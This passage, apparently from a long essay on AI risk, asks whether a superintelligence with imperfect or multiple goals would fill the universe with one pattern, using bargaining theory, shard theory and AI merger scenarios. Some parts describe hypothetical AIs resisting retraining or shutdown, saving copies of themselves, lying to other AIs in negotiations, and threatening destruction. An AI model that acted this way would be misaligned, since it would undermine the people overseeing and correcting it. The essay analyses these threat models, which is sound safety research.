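A fall from 16 to 14 is not a catastrophe, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions to guarantee one. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute ensure this, given some technical assumptions. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum value. Then, for any outcome, however bad, there is a minimum low enough that the robot will end up with a worse one.

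A small extension shows why giving a goal a low weight differs from leaving it out. Suppose people care about comfort and freedom, and each is worth 1 − e^−x points at level x, so their combined score stays below 2. The sum of the two levels can't exceed a fixed limit, and freedom can't fall below −10. One AI values comfort as people do but gives freedom a millionth of the weight they give it. Another values comfort but ignores freedom.

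| Total to divide | Freedom at a millionth of its weight | People's score | Freedom when omitted | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | −998 | −10 | −22,024 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 1.95 | −10 | −22,024 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 2.00 | −10 | −22,024 |

With no spare resources, even the AI that cares slightly about freedom does terrible damage. With more resources, it gives people nearly everything they want, while the other AI never improves. But the first AI improves only because its score for comfort levels off too. If it got a full point for every extra unit of comfort, it would push freedom down to −10 in every row.

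The model is pessimistic in assuming that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others, which means that nothing the objective leaves out is ever useful to the robot. In reality, an AI that needed human workers would have to keep them fed whether or not it cared about them, though a superintelligence with better machines probably wouldn't need them. The second condition also matters less for survival than it might seem, because the first result alone is enough to reduce the number of people to zero, even though that isn't an unlimited loss.

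One of the paper's remedies resembles leaving people alone. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute unchanged and values the mentioned ones as people do, any gain in its score is also a gain for people. This is difficult because the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

### Whether slightly wrong values must be worthless

Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile, and that losing a single part of it could make the future worth almost nothing, though he doesn't claim this of every part. Besides the loss of boredom, his examples include a future in which people are kept in machines that simulate a good life, and one full of flourishing beings who aren't conscious. He has also suggested that if an exact description of worthwhile happiness were altered at random, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly.

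The best argument Carlsmith finds for this is about extreme search. Slightly wrong values may agree with the right ones about ordinary options but not in a much larger search, as happened with the charity's calorie count. The option that scored highest on the wrong values might then be no better than a random arrangement of matter when judged by the right ones. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because somebody still has to explain when and why the two sets of values stop agreeing.

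Carlsmith also notices that the argument applies to people. Some of his friends would be happy with an endlessly repeated perfect experience, or with life in a simulation. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would want to fill the universe with different things, and each would look like a paperclip maximizer to the other. You might not even trust your future self, because reading a book or falling in love could slightly change your values. Carlsmith doesn't accept these conclusions. He thinks that with that much power, a great many humans would do far better than paperclips. This suggests either that small differences aren't always fatal or that people would agree more closely after reflection, though he says nobody has shown that they would.

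Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, thinks the usual examples are unrepresentative. In them, someone tries to write down what is good and forgets consciousness, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learned faces from many examples might get every face slightly wrong and still produce things that anyone would call faces. She expects values learned from examples to be imperfect in the same way, and much less destructive.

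This comparison works better for an AI that imitates than for one that maximizes. A program that produces typical faces stays close to its examples, but one that searches every possible picture for the highest "face" score has no reason to. In a separate essay, Carlsmith imagines an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of all three. It is an open question how hard this AI would have to optimize before its behaviour became terrible, and comparing it to a paperclip maximizer makes the answer look more obvious than it is.

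Grace's other doubt is about time. If an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever, small errors in those values are a serious problem, though she isn't sure they would destroy everything. If AIs gain influence gradually, people can correct them, and the outcome depends on whether the corrections keep up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly find in their model that people can make steady gains with an incomplete objective if they keep replacing it with one that includes whatever they now care about most. For this to work, the AI must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with their ability to change its objective. An AI that had already taken control would have every reason to interfere with that ability.

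## Bargaining among the drives of one AI

An AI using Yudkowsky's formula adds up the hundred terms and does whatever scores highest, with no bargaining among them. People who expect an AI to have a messy collection of drives often picture something more like a committee, where each drive has a member who can hold out for a better deal or refuse to go along. If an AI made decisions that way, a goal that would get nothing from a sum might still get something.

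### Values as bids

The best-known version of this picture for AI is Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory*. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) proposes that human values are influences on our decisions, called shards, that become active in particular situations. Suppose you tell a joke and your friend smiles. Your brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and after enough smiles you have a friendship shard, which affects what you do when friends are around.

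Pope and Turner compare choosing a plan to bidding. When a child sees a pouch of juice, the juice shard bids for plans that end in drinking the juice, while other shards bid for other plans. A bid here is just the strength of a shard's influence, and the shard doesn't need to be intelligent enough to know it is bidding.

One reader pointed out that this resembles an existing account of how a lamprey, a parasitic fish, decides what to do. Separate regions of its brain send signals for fleeing, mating or tracking prey, and another structure lets the strongest signal through and blocks the rest. But a lamprey doesn't bargain, so if its urge to flee has a strength of 6 and its urge to mate a strength of 5, it flees, and the urge to mate has no effect on what it does.

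Bargaining requires drives that can take account of the future. The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* suggests that a large neural network could contain shards sophisticated enough for us to model them as negotiating. Such negotiation might explain why people sometimes fail to do what they have decided to do. A critic saw a major gap in the theory because it begins with reflexes such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with rational negotiators, without explaining how one becomes the other. Another reader said that shard theory is mostly a way of looking at minds and hasn't discovered anything yet.

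### Whether a love of diamonds survives

Turner sketched how developers might train an AI to care about diamonds, which he chose because they are much simpler than human values. In his scenario, the training succeeds if the AI makes a lot of diamonds, even if it kills everyone.

The AI first learns about the world from a large amount of data and by imitating people. Developers then put it in a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds, but penalize it for approaching chairs, sapphires or other shiny objects. They give it harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess games, with a diamond at the end of each. They also offer it gambles, rewarding it when it takes a 50% chance of five diamonds over a guaranteed two.

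The AI comes to want other things too, including power, reward, winning games and, weakly, human approval. Eventually it understands its own training and notices that further training could weaken its interest in diamonds. If diamonds are still its main motive, it will try to prevent this. It might save earlier versions of itself and restore one if its values start to change.

The shards also interfere with one another. Suppose the AI wants both to have diamonds and to look at them, and it misses a brief chance to acquire 100 distant diamonds because it has stopped to look at some nearby. Acquiring the distant ones first and looking at the others later would have satisfied both desires better. Turner expects a reflective AI to remove conflicts like this through a *value handshake*, a term that usually refers to different AIs agreeing on one compromise goal. Here the agreement is among the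 shards active in one AI at the time, and it results in a single utility function that applies everywhere.

Soares doubts that a love of diamonds would get that far. He expects training on hard tasks to produce many drives to understand the world or use memory efficiently. Any drives related to diamonds might be about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style or being close to a diamond. The outcome of the AI's reflection on its drives would depend heavily on how it settled the conflicts among them.

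Soares notes that most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about people who are far away, or decide that caring so much about those nearby was a mistake. Similarly, someone may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group while feeling slightly uneasy about it. We can't predict from the strength of these feelings whether the enjoyment will survive reflection. Soares concludes that the AI would probably fill the universe with something that isn't diamond.

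Turner replied that a strong diamond shard would oppose any new utility function that led to no diamonds. He accepted that reflection can eliminate a shard, but expected this mainly when the shard conflicts directly with other powerful shards, as spite conflicts with kindness. A drive to make staples conflicts with a drive to make diamonds only because both need materials and energy, so the two could trade. He suggested that one kind of comet might be better for staples and another for diamonds.

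Turner's reply is persuasive about a drive that is strong and active when the AI settles its values, but less so about one that becomes active only in certain situations. If an AI feels kindness only when it can see someone suffering, and it rewrites its values while studying its own code, kindness may have no influence on the result. An AI could also keep several drives and still build very little variety. In the comet example, even if the bargaining went as Turner hopes, the AI would turn some comets into staples and the others into diamonds.

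### When a mind must add up its goals

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups of people that also applies to groups of drives. It assumes that the mind and all its drives rank gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities, and that the mind is indifferent between two gambles whenever every drive is. The mind's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the drives' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. If the mind also prefers any gamble that at least one drive prefers and no drive opposes, every weight can be positive.

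An example shows why other rules fail. Suppose a mind has 10 units of steel to divide between two drives, and each drive gets one point per unit it receives. The mind could split the steel equally or give it all to the winner of a coin toss. Each drive expects 5 points either way, so neither has a preference. But a mind that multiplies the drives' points gives 25 to the equal split and 0 to either result of the toss. It prefers the split even though neither drive does, which breaks the third condition.

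The mind could multiply the *expected* scores instead, so that both plans are worth 25. It would then prefer tossing the coin to either possible result, which an agent that ranks gambles by expected utility can't do. A parent with two children and one sweet may likewise prefer tossing a coin to choosing a child, but a parent who followed this rule would toss the coin again after it landed.

Harsanyi's theorem shows that if an AI is an ideal maximizer and respects the preferences its drives share, it must combine those drives by a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't show that every mind must meet these conditions, and it doesn't determine the weights. A drive with a very small positive weight may get nothing.

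### Splitting the steel

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for settling bargains. It requires a *disagreement point*, what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point.

Suppose two drives share one unit of a resource. The first scores 3 points per unit and the second scores 1, and both score nothing if they can't agree. If the first drive receives a share x, it scores 3x and the other scores 1 − x. The equal-weight sum of their scores is 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, which is highest when x is 1, so the first drive gets everything. The Nash product of their scores is 3x(1 − x). Its slope is 3 − 6x, which is zero when x is a half, so each drive gets half.

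If the first drive got 3,000 points per unit instead of 3, the Nash product would still be highest at a half, so the split wouldn't change. Nash wanted a rule that didn't depend on the units each party uses to measure its utility, chose only Pareto optimal outcomes, treated parties in identical positions alike, and gave the same answer if somebody removed an option it would not have chosen. He proved that maximizing the product is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

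The division can depend heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each drive would get without an agreement. Suppose the first drive would seize 0.6 of the resource and the second 0.2, and the struggle would waste the rest. If x is the first drive's share, the Nash product is then 3(x − 0.6)(0.8 − x), which is highest at x = 0.7. Each drive keeps what it could have seized, and they divide the remaining 0.2 equally. If one drive would simply win, as in the lamprey, it would get everything without an agreement and have no reason to share. So a bargain protects a weak drive only if that drive can get something for itself or hinder the others.

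A bargain among drives can change how many goals the AI serves without changing how efficiently it serves each one. If a paperclip drive gets half the steel, the AI will still use that steel to make the smallest objects that count as paperclips. If a hundred drives with equal bargaining power each favor a different kind of object, the AI will make a hundred kinds instead of one, still with at most one pattern per goal.

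### A fair deal that ends in one pattern

Even the equal split may not last if the drives can bargain about the future. An AI with the two drives from the first example could become an ordinary maximizer by weighting the first drive's score by 1 and the second's by 3. A unit of the resource would then be worth 3 points whichever drive received it, so the AI would be indifferent among all splits, including the fair one.

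Now suppose the resource is equally likely to be worth 3.3 or 2.7 points per unit to the first drive, and nobody yet knows which. Under the agreed weights, the AI will give everything to the first drive if the figure is 3.3 and everything to the second if it is 2.7. Before the figure is known, the first drive's expected score is half of 3.3, or 1.65 points, compared with 1.5 from an equal split. The second drive's expected score is still half a point. A slightly different agreement could share the gain, so that both drives have higher expected scores than under an equal split, even though one of them will probably get nothing.

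In a discussion of Ngo's work, one participant defended this kind of merger. They granted that one party would often end up with all the cake, but pointed out that each could expect a bit more cake when they made the agreement. Fair, early bargaining among its drives could therefore lead the AI to fill the universe with one pattern. The argument works for linear goals, but a drive that values each additional piece less than the last would lose a lot by gambling its whole share, so it should hold out for a split.

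### Drives with a veto

Variety has a better chance if each drive can block changes. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth describes someone who prefers pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. If they have a pizza with one topping, they won't swap it for a pizza with only the other. These preferences are *incomplete*, because the person ranks neither topping above the other.

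Someone who prefers to keep whichever pizza they already have, pepperoni or mushroom, isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent person would swap for a penny. Wentworth shows that a committee of two *subagents*, parts of a mind with their own goals, would behave the same way if one wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushroom, and both had to agree to any change. He argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that don't go round in circles. A mind with circular preferences might pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up where it started with less money, which the committee would never do.

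The committee's choices can also depend on its history. Wentworth compares it to a financial market, where two histories can lead to the same prices but leave different people rich. He thinks human behaviour also depends heavily on history, and would bet that a complete brain scan would reveal several optimizers negotiating rather than one.

If each of an AI's drives can veto any change, anything that already exists might survive as long as one drive defends it. Suppose the AI has a strong drive to make staples and a weak one to preserve forests. The weak drive can block the AI from clearing a forest, no matter how much stronger the staple drive is or how many staples the AI could make from the iron underneath. A weak drive to preserve people would likewise protect them much better with a veto than with a tiny weight in a sum of the AI's goals.

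A veto protects only what some drive wants to keep. Most matter is gas and rock, and if no drive objects to turning it into staples, the AI can fill nearly all of space with them. Once the AI has turned an asteroid into staples, the staple drive can veto the forest drive's plan to turn it into a park. The AI might therefore preserve what its drives valued at the start and fill the rest of space with whatever the drive that acts first makes.

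### Trading the vetoes away

Wentworth later changed his mind and credits Soares with persuading him. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that drives with vetoes would do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of those vetoes. In their example, they are the subagents and assign the following scores to pizzas.

| Pizza | David's score | John's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
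| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share one pizza and occasionally get a chance to swap it. John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If John allowed the first swap and David the second, they could sometimes get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

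The deal has to allow for how often each swap comes up. Suppose that over 100 evenings they have mushroom and are offered anchovy 20 times, and have anchovy and are offered pepperoni 80 times. If both gave up their vetoes completely, David's total would fall from 260 points to 220. So John gives up his veto, while David accepts only a one-in-four chance of losing his. On average they then have 80 anchovy pizzas, as before, and 20 pepperoni pizzas in place of 20 mushroom ones. David expects 280 points instead of 260, and John 140 instead of 120.

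Wentworth and Lorell say a deal like this is possible whenever the committee prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The drives should keep making deals until no such case is left, at which point the committee behaves like a single maximizer. Their argument doesn't apply to the original pepperoni and mushroom example, because pepperoni and mushroom are the only pair the committee has no preference between. But it would apply if there were also a slightly better mushroom pizza and the committee had no preference between it and pepperoni. An AI choosing among all possible futures would presumably find slightly better versions of almost everything.

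Bargaining weakens the hope that vetoes would protect whatever already exists. After making its deals, the forest drive would have a weight in a utility function instead of a veto. It would presumably have gained something in return, perhaps a good chance of a larger forest elsewhere. But any particular forest would survive only if the AI valued it more than the staples that could replace it.

Wentworth and Lorell admit that their argument isn't rigorous. It treats the subagents as short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they make contracts, and it assumes the subagents agree about which offers are likely. If David expected many more offers of pepperoni than John did, there might be no odds that both would accept, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement. Wentworth and Lorell also note that most economists think real markets don't behave like a single maximizer. If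 those economists are right, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

Contracts between strangers take a lot of effort to write and enforce, which may be why not all of them get made. The drives of one AI might make deals much more easily. In Turner's story, the AI can read and edit its own workings and test changes on copies of itself, so a drive could check that the others were keeping their side of a deal.

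The merged mind could still care whether each of its original drives received a share. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker N says a market could become an agent that cares how goods are distributed among its participants. It could put a different value on Alice gaining 25,000 peppers and losing 10,000 mushrooms than on Bob doing so. An AI that cared about its drives in this way would be a maximizer that prefers fair division, provided that its drives had agreed to this instead of the more profitable gamble.

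### Keeping preferences incomplete

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), by Petersen, disputes the claim that incomplete preferences lead an agent to make choices it would regard as worse. This matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build an AI that lets people shut it down. His method might stop working if every such AI had reason to complete its preferences.

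Petersen's agent considers whole plans instead of one swap at a time. It rules out any plan that is worse by its own preferences than another available plan, and then picks freely among those that remain. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and knows it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so it won't keep the mushroom. It may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, because it has no preference between them. Petersen proves that an agent like this never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

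Petersen also considers whether such an agent would come to behave as if its preferences were complete. He imagines a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred that option all along. If the agent faces choices it had never thought of, its earlier decisions can settle some of the comparisons it had left open, but Petersen shows that the number it can settle is permanently limited. One critic replied that an agent that commits to a plan at the start has completed its preferences all at once.

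Even if Petersen is right, his agent doesn't protect forests the way a committee with vetoes does. When the committee can't compare two options, it keeps what it has, but Petersen's agent may choose either. If it couldn't compare a forest with a heap of staples, it might keep the forest or clear it. Petersen's proposal defends incomplete preferences but gives up the bias toward the present state that made them look like a promising way to preserve variety.

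### A parliament of goals

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed a different procedure in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Someone who is unsure which ethical theory is correct imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. Under one voting rule, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so a minority always has something to trade. An AI could use the same procedure with its goals in place of the theories.

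Suppose 60 delegates want staples, 40 want clocks, and there are 1,000 units of steel. A majority vote would give all the steel to staples. A lottery weighted by votes would give clocks a 40% chance of getting it all. If each goal's value is proportional to the steel it receives, the delegates are indifferent between the lottery and a 60–40 split. But if the value is the square root of the steel, the clock delegates get 20 points from a guaranteed 400 units and an average of only about 12.6 from the lottery. The staple delegates also do better with the split, getting about 24.5 points instead of 19, so all the delegates should agree to split the steel rather than hold the lottery.

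Trading could help a goal with very few votes even more, because its delegate could bargain for what it wanted most. If one delegate in a hundred cared about people, it could offer to give up its claim on 1% of the galaxies in return for the Earth. The other delegates would gain far more than they gave up. If they accepted, the AI would still fill the galaxies with staples and clocks, but it would leave the Earth for people.

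One forum post argued that an AI with several competing goals would learn to value settling conflicts, and would fill the universe with tiny artificial conflicts that it could settle as fast as possible. A reader replied that an AI run as a moral parliament wouldn't do this. In his version, the AI picks at random among the actions that are acceptable under every one of its goals, so it would not carry out the plan if the plan were unacceptable under even one of them. The original poster conceded the point.

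The reader is right about that plan, because an AI can compromise without valuing compromise. His procedure could also prevent other kinds of tiling, but mainly because it doesn't maximize anything. Suppose any plan that makes at least a million staples satisfies the staple goal. The AI might choose a plan that makes a million large ones, or one that makes a million small ones and leaves the remaining steel alone. It has no particular reason to make the kind of staple that takes the fewest resources and still counts. But the result depends heavily on how much each goal requires. If two linear goals each required 60% of the steel, no plan could satisfy both.

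Newberry and Ord's delegates are more ambitious and bargain for the best deal they can get. If they all represented goals about numbers of objects, they would divide the steel, and each group would make as many of its objects as it could from its share. A parliament would reliably prevent tiling only if some delegates objected to tiling itself and had enough votes, or a veto, to stop it.

### Minds that stay coalitions

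In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo returns to the idea that an AI might protect its goals from being simplified into squiggles. An AI with many goals could be a coalition, and each member would have good reason to resist any simplification that left it out.

After leaving OpenAI, Ngo made this part of a broader project, a "scale-free" theory of agency that would use the same principles to describe drives in a mind, people in a company and perhaps countries in an alliance. He presented it as a rough sketch that included half-formed ideas. The theory treats an agent as a group of cooperating subagents, whereas the standard view starts from an agent with one set of beliefs and one goal. According to a critic who had heard him speak, Ngo thinks a mind needs subagents to handle hard problems, especially those that require inventing new concepts.

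Ngo objects that the merger in which one party may end up with all the cake quickly breaks down if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Standard theory treats such difficulties as messy details, but he takes them as hints that the theory is missing something. For example, the merged AI gives everything to whichever drive can make better use of the resource. If it relies on the paperclip drive's own estimate, that drive will do best by always reporting 3.3 points per unit, whatever the true figure. The other drive would then get nothing, and if it foresaw this, it should refuse the merger or insist on a fixed share.

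How much this matters depends on whether one drive can deceive another inside a single mind. An AI that understood itself perfectly could check the figure. An AI spread across many stars might not be able to, because messages between its parts would take years. Those parts might keep separate shares indefinitely. A lasting coalition of a thousand goals could then build a thousand kinds of object, while a merged AI might build only one.

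One participant in a discussion of shard theory listed several ways an AI could fall short of the ideal of a single maximizer and still fill space with granite spheres. It could have all the biases people have, or it could have five goals, only one of them about outcomes in the world. It could even spend one second in five trying to make spheres and the other four trying not to be turned off. With billions of years available, spending a fifth of its time on the spheres would only delay them.

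Ngo's theory is unfinished. *Richard Ngo*, an undated page about the research he supervises at the training programme MATS, says existing frameworks don't describe agents that model, merge with or threaten one another very well. One recent student project treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game whose interests only partly agree. Coalitional agency gives a reason to doubt that every mind ends up with one goal, but without a worked-out account of when a coalition holds together and when one member absorbs the rest, it gives no estimate of how many goals would survive.

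## Compromises between several AIs

Separate AIs can bargain much as the drives of one mind can, but each has its own territory and weapons, and none can look inside the others. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined how two of them might avoid a war in his 2018 post "The Hour I First Believed". LessWrong's *Values handshakes* reproduces the passage. Humans have made an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have made one that wants thumbtacks. If the two fight, either could lose everything. The winner would have spent resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and might end up too weak to resist a third party. The loser might do something terrible to thwart the winner, such as destroying the universe. And if both AIs can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight.

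A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI could sign a treaty and divide the universe, but Alexander thinks they would do better to merge. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a conflict, each can replace its programming with that of a new superintelligence that wants paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". This is a value handshake, the kind of merger that Turner expects among the shards of one AI. The merged AI could use each resource for whichever object it suited best, and would deal with anyone else as a single agent.

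### Why merging might be cheap

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) makes an economic case for merging. It starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and employees don't always do what the owners want.

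Two AIs could avoid that last problem by building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it everything they know and own. The new AI would pursue exactly what the agreement specified, so nobody would need to keep supervising it. Its makers would check its goals once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

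AIs that couldn't merge could each adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that they had really done so. Dai notes that this might stop when only two groups were left, because nobody else could act as the third party.

Two months later, Dai found a case where his plan fails. In Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one AI scores a point if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another scores a point if at least 60% becomes staples. They can't both succeed. A merged AI that added their scores would pursue whichever goal had the better chance, however slightly, so the other AI would refuse to merge. Both might accept an even chance of success, but an AI that maximizes its expected score can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Dai suggests that the AIs might therefore agree to build a successor that is irrational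 under standard theory. They could also toss the coin first and build an ordinary maximizer with the winner's goal, if the loser had no way to back out. Either way, most of the universe would become one kind of object.

### The steps of a deal

The AIs first have to estimate what each would get without a deal. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of all resources, it can expect 54% of the universe from fighting, and the thumbtack AI can expect 36%. Any deal that gives the paperclip AI between 54% and 64% is better for both. The Nash bargaining solution splits the 10% that peace saves equally, so the paperclip AI gets 59%.

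But if each AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each will demand at least 54%, and no division can satisfy both. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) suggests that such disagreements may be one reason animals fight. Two evenly matched bull seals could divide a harem of a hundred cows equally and avoid injury, but they would have to agree that they were evenly matched, and each has a reason to look stronger than it is.

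An AI can also get a better deal by making war worse for the other AI. Suppose the thumbtack AI commits itself to destroying half of whatever is left if it loses the war. The paperclip AI can then expect only 27% from fighting, while the thumbtack AI still expects 36%. The Nash solution now gives the paperclip AI 45.5% instead of 59%. The threat takes no resources from the thumbtack AI unless it loses the war and has to carry it out. If the paperclip AI doesn't believe the threat, or has already made an incompatible one, half of what remains after the war may be destroyed for nothing.

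Once the AIs have agreed on how to share resources, they need to give their successor a goal that will produce those shares. If the successor maximized a simple sum of two linear goals, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would make only the object that added more to the sum per unit of resources. Tomasik overlooks this when he adds the values of a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer with weights of 2 and 1, and concludes that two-thirds of resources will go to paperclips. To get that division, the successor would have to add the logarithms of the two totals with the same weights, or follow a rule that fixed the shares.

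Each AI then has to find out what the other wants. An AI that lied completely about its goal would get a successor that pursued the false goal, so it has some reason to be honest. But it could gain from smaller lies. For example, an AI with no interest in Jupiter could claim a strong wish to dismantle it, then accept concessions for leaving it alone. Even an honest AI might not be able to state its goal, because the goal could be spread through a neural network that nobody, including the AI, fully understood. The AIs might still be able to isolate the parts of their networks that score outcomes and build a successor that maximized a weighted average of those scores.

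The last step is for both AIs to hand over control to a merged AI. Because an AI is software, either one could secretly keep a copy of itself with its old goal, and that copy could later rebuild its forces and demand new terms. The merged AI would have a strong reason to keep the compromise goal, but the hidden copy would not. If the two AIs instead stayed separate and only promised to change their goals, either could change back once it was strong enough. A deal is therefore safest if both sides give up everything at the same moment, but that is also when cheating would gain an AI the most.

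### When the AIs disagree about the facts

Merging can also fail because the AIs have different beliefs. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find an alien safe whose contents are worth 3 points to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which could otherwise earn 2 points. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own combination, expecting 2.7 points. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, so it would expect only 1.35 points from trying either one and would try neither. The AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

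Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a policy for a machine owned by two parties must meet two conditions to be Pareto optimal, meaning that it can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off. The policy must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party's goal. It must also multiply the weight on each party's goal by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed, so the party that predicted better gains influence.

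Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI start with equal weights. The paperclip AI gives a 0.9 probability that a star will explode this century, and the staple AI gives 0.3. If the star explodes, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1. If it doesn't, they become 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, a ratio of 1 to 7. The table shows what the machine does in each case if a paperclip and a staple take the same resources to make.

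| What happens | Ratio of weights, paperclips to staples | Paperclips' share with logarithmic goals | Paperclips' share with linear goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star explodes | 3 to 1 | 75% | 100% |
| It doesn't explode | 1 to 7 | 12.5% | 0% |

If their goals are linear, both AIs prefer this bet to an equal split. The paperclip AI expects to get 90% of the universe on average and the staple AI expects 70%, rather than 50% each. Their expectations add up to more than 100% because they disagree about the star.

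Even parties with diminishing returns may agree to gamble when their predictions differ. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each get 20 points from half a cake and 30 from a whole one, so they would normally share. Alice is 90% sure that their robot will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27 points. Critch shows that no robot with fixed weights could make this deal for them.

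The weights keep changing as long as the AIs disagree. If they disagreed in the same way about ten unconnected stars and nine of them exploded, the paperclip AI's weight would be about 2,800 times the staple AI's. With logarithmic goals, staples would get less than 0.04% of the resources. So a fair compromise that both AIs agreed to could end up serving one goal almost entirely.

Critch's result requires the parties to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, an assumption he calls critical. Superintelligences might instead treat each other's opinions as evidence and come to agree, and Tomasik expects very rational agents to have little trouble doing so. If they shared the same beliefs, their weights would stay fixed, and Critch's rule would reduce to the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem. Critch also leaves open how to stop the parties from misreporting their beliefs or exaggerating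 how well they would do without a deal.

### Dividing space or sharing a pattern

Tomasik describes two agreements that factions could reach before they send out their first self-copying probes. They could give each faction its own part of the universe, or agree on a "compromise payload" and spread it everywhere.

If the factions divide the universe and their goals call for different objects, there will be at least one kind of object for each faction, though one kind, such as staples, might fill a million neighbouring galaxies. A shared payload could preserve the same variety if it contained separate factories for each faction's objects. If it contained a single hybrid object instead, every galaxy might look the same.

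Tomasik gives the example of a staple that can hold paperclips inside it. Suppose one unit of metal can make 100 paperclips, 100 plain staples, or 90 staples holding a total of 50 paperclips. A paperclip AI and a staple AI have 300 units of metal between them, and the paperclip AI is twice as powerful.

| Plan | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| 200 units for paperclips, 100 for plain staples | 20,000 | 10,000 |
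| 180 units for paperclips, 120 for filled staples | 24,000 | 10,800 |
| 300 units for filled staples | 15,000 | 27,000 |

Both AIs prefer the second plan to the first. The staple AI gets more metal in return for using the hybrid design, so it gains from being able to help the paperclip AI as well as from its power. The universe still contains two kinds of object, because filled staples alone would leave the paperclip AI worse off. But if a unit of metal made 90 staples holding 90 paperclips, filled staples alone would provide 27,000 of each. Both AIs would then do much better than under the first plan, and the universe would contain only one kind of object.

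A hybrid pattern that serves several AIs' goals threatens variety more than a border that divides space between them. The better the hybrid serves each AI's goals, the more reason the AIs have to use it. It also makes the agreement easier to enforce, because no AI can cheat by settling more than its share if every probe carries the same pattern.

Borders would be hard to police. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, is about 110 million light-years across. Representatives of its most distant factions would need 55 million years to reach a congress in the middle and another 55 million to send back the decisions. Tomasik calculates that the factions could hold about 10,000 rounds of talks in a trillion years. A faction that broke the agreement could also destroy the inspectors. Tomasik suggests keeping members of every faction in each galaxy to restrain one another.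 He also doubts that any mind could keep its goals unchanged for billions of years, so even copies of the same payload might develop different goals and come into conflict, which would harm the compromise but might increase variety.

### What trade could achieve

On a hopeful view, these bargains could give everyone most of what they want. Tomasik, who mainly wants to reduce suffering, imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If the two sides have equal power, each has a 50% chance of getting everything, which averages 50 points out of 100. But the ecologists may care most about rare species and majestic animals. The welfarists could keep those, remove many of the insects, and offer robot animals or simulations without pain. Each side might then get 60 points for certain. If power is divided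 80 to 20 in the ecologists' favour, Tomasik estimates that the Nash bargaining solution would give them about 88 points and the welfarists about 34.

Compromise brings larger gains when one side needs only limited resources to be satisfied. Someone who wants one immortal copy of herself would gain enormously by trading a tiny chance of owning the universe for a guarantee of that copy. Tomasik also describes agents that would refuse to compromise, such as one that values a mind in proportion to the square of its size. It would value half the universe only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would prefer a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed half.

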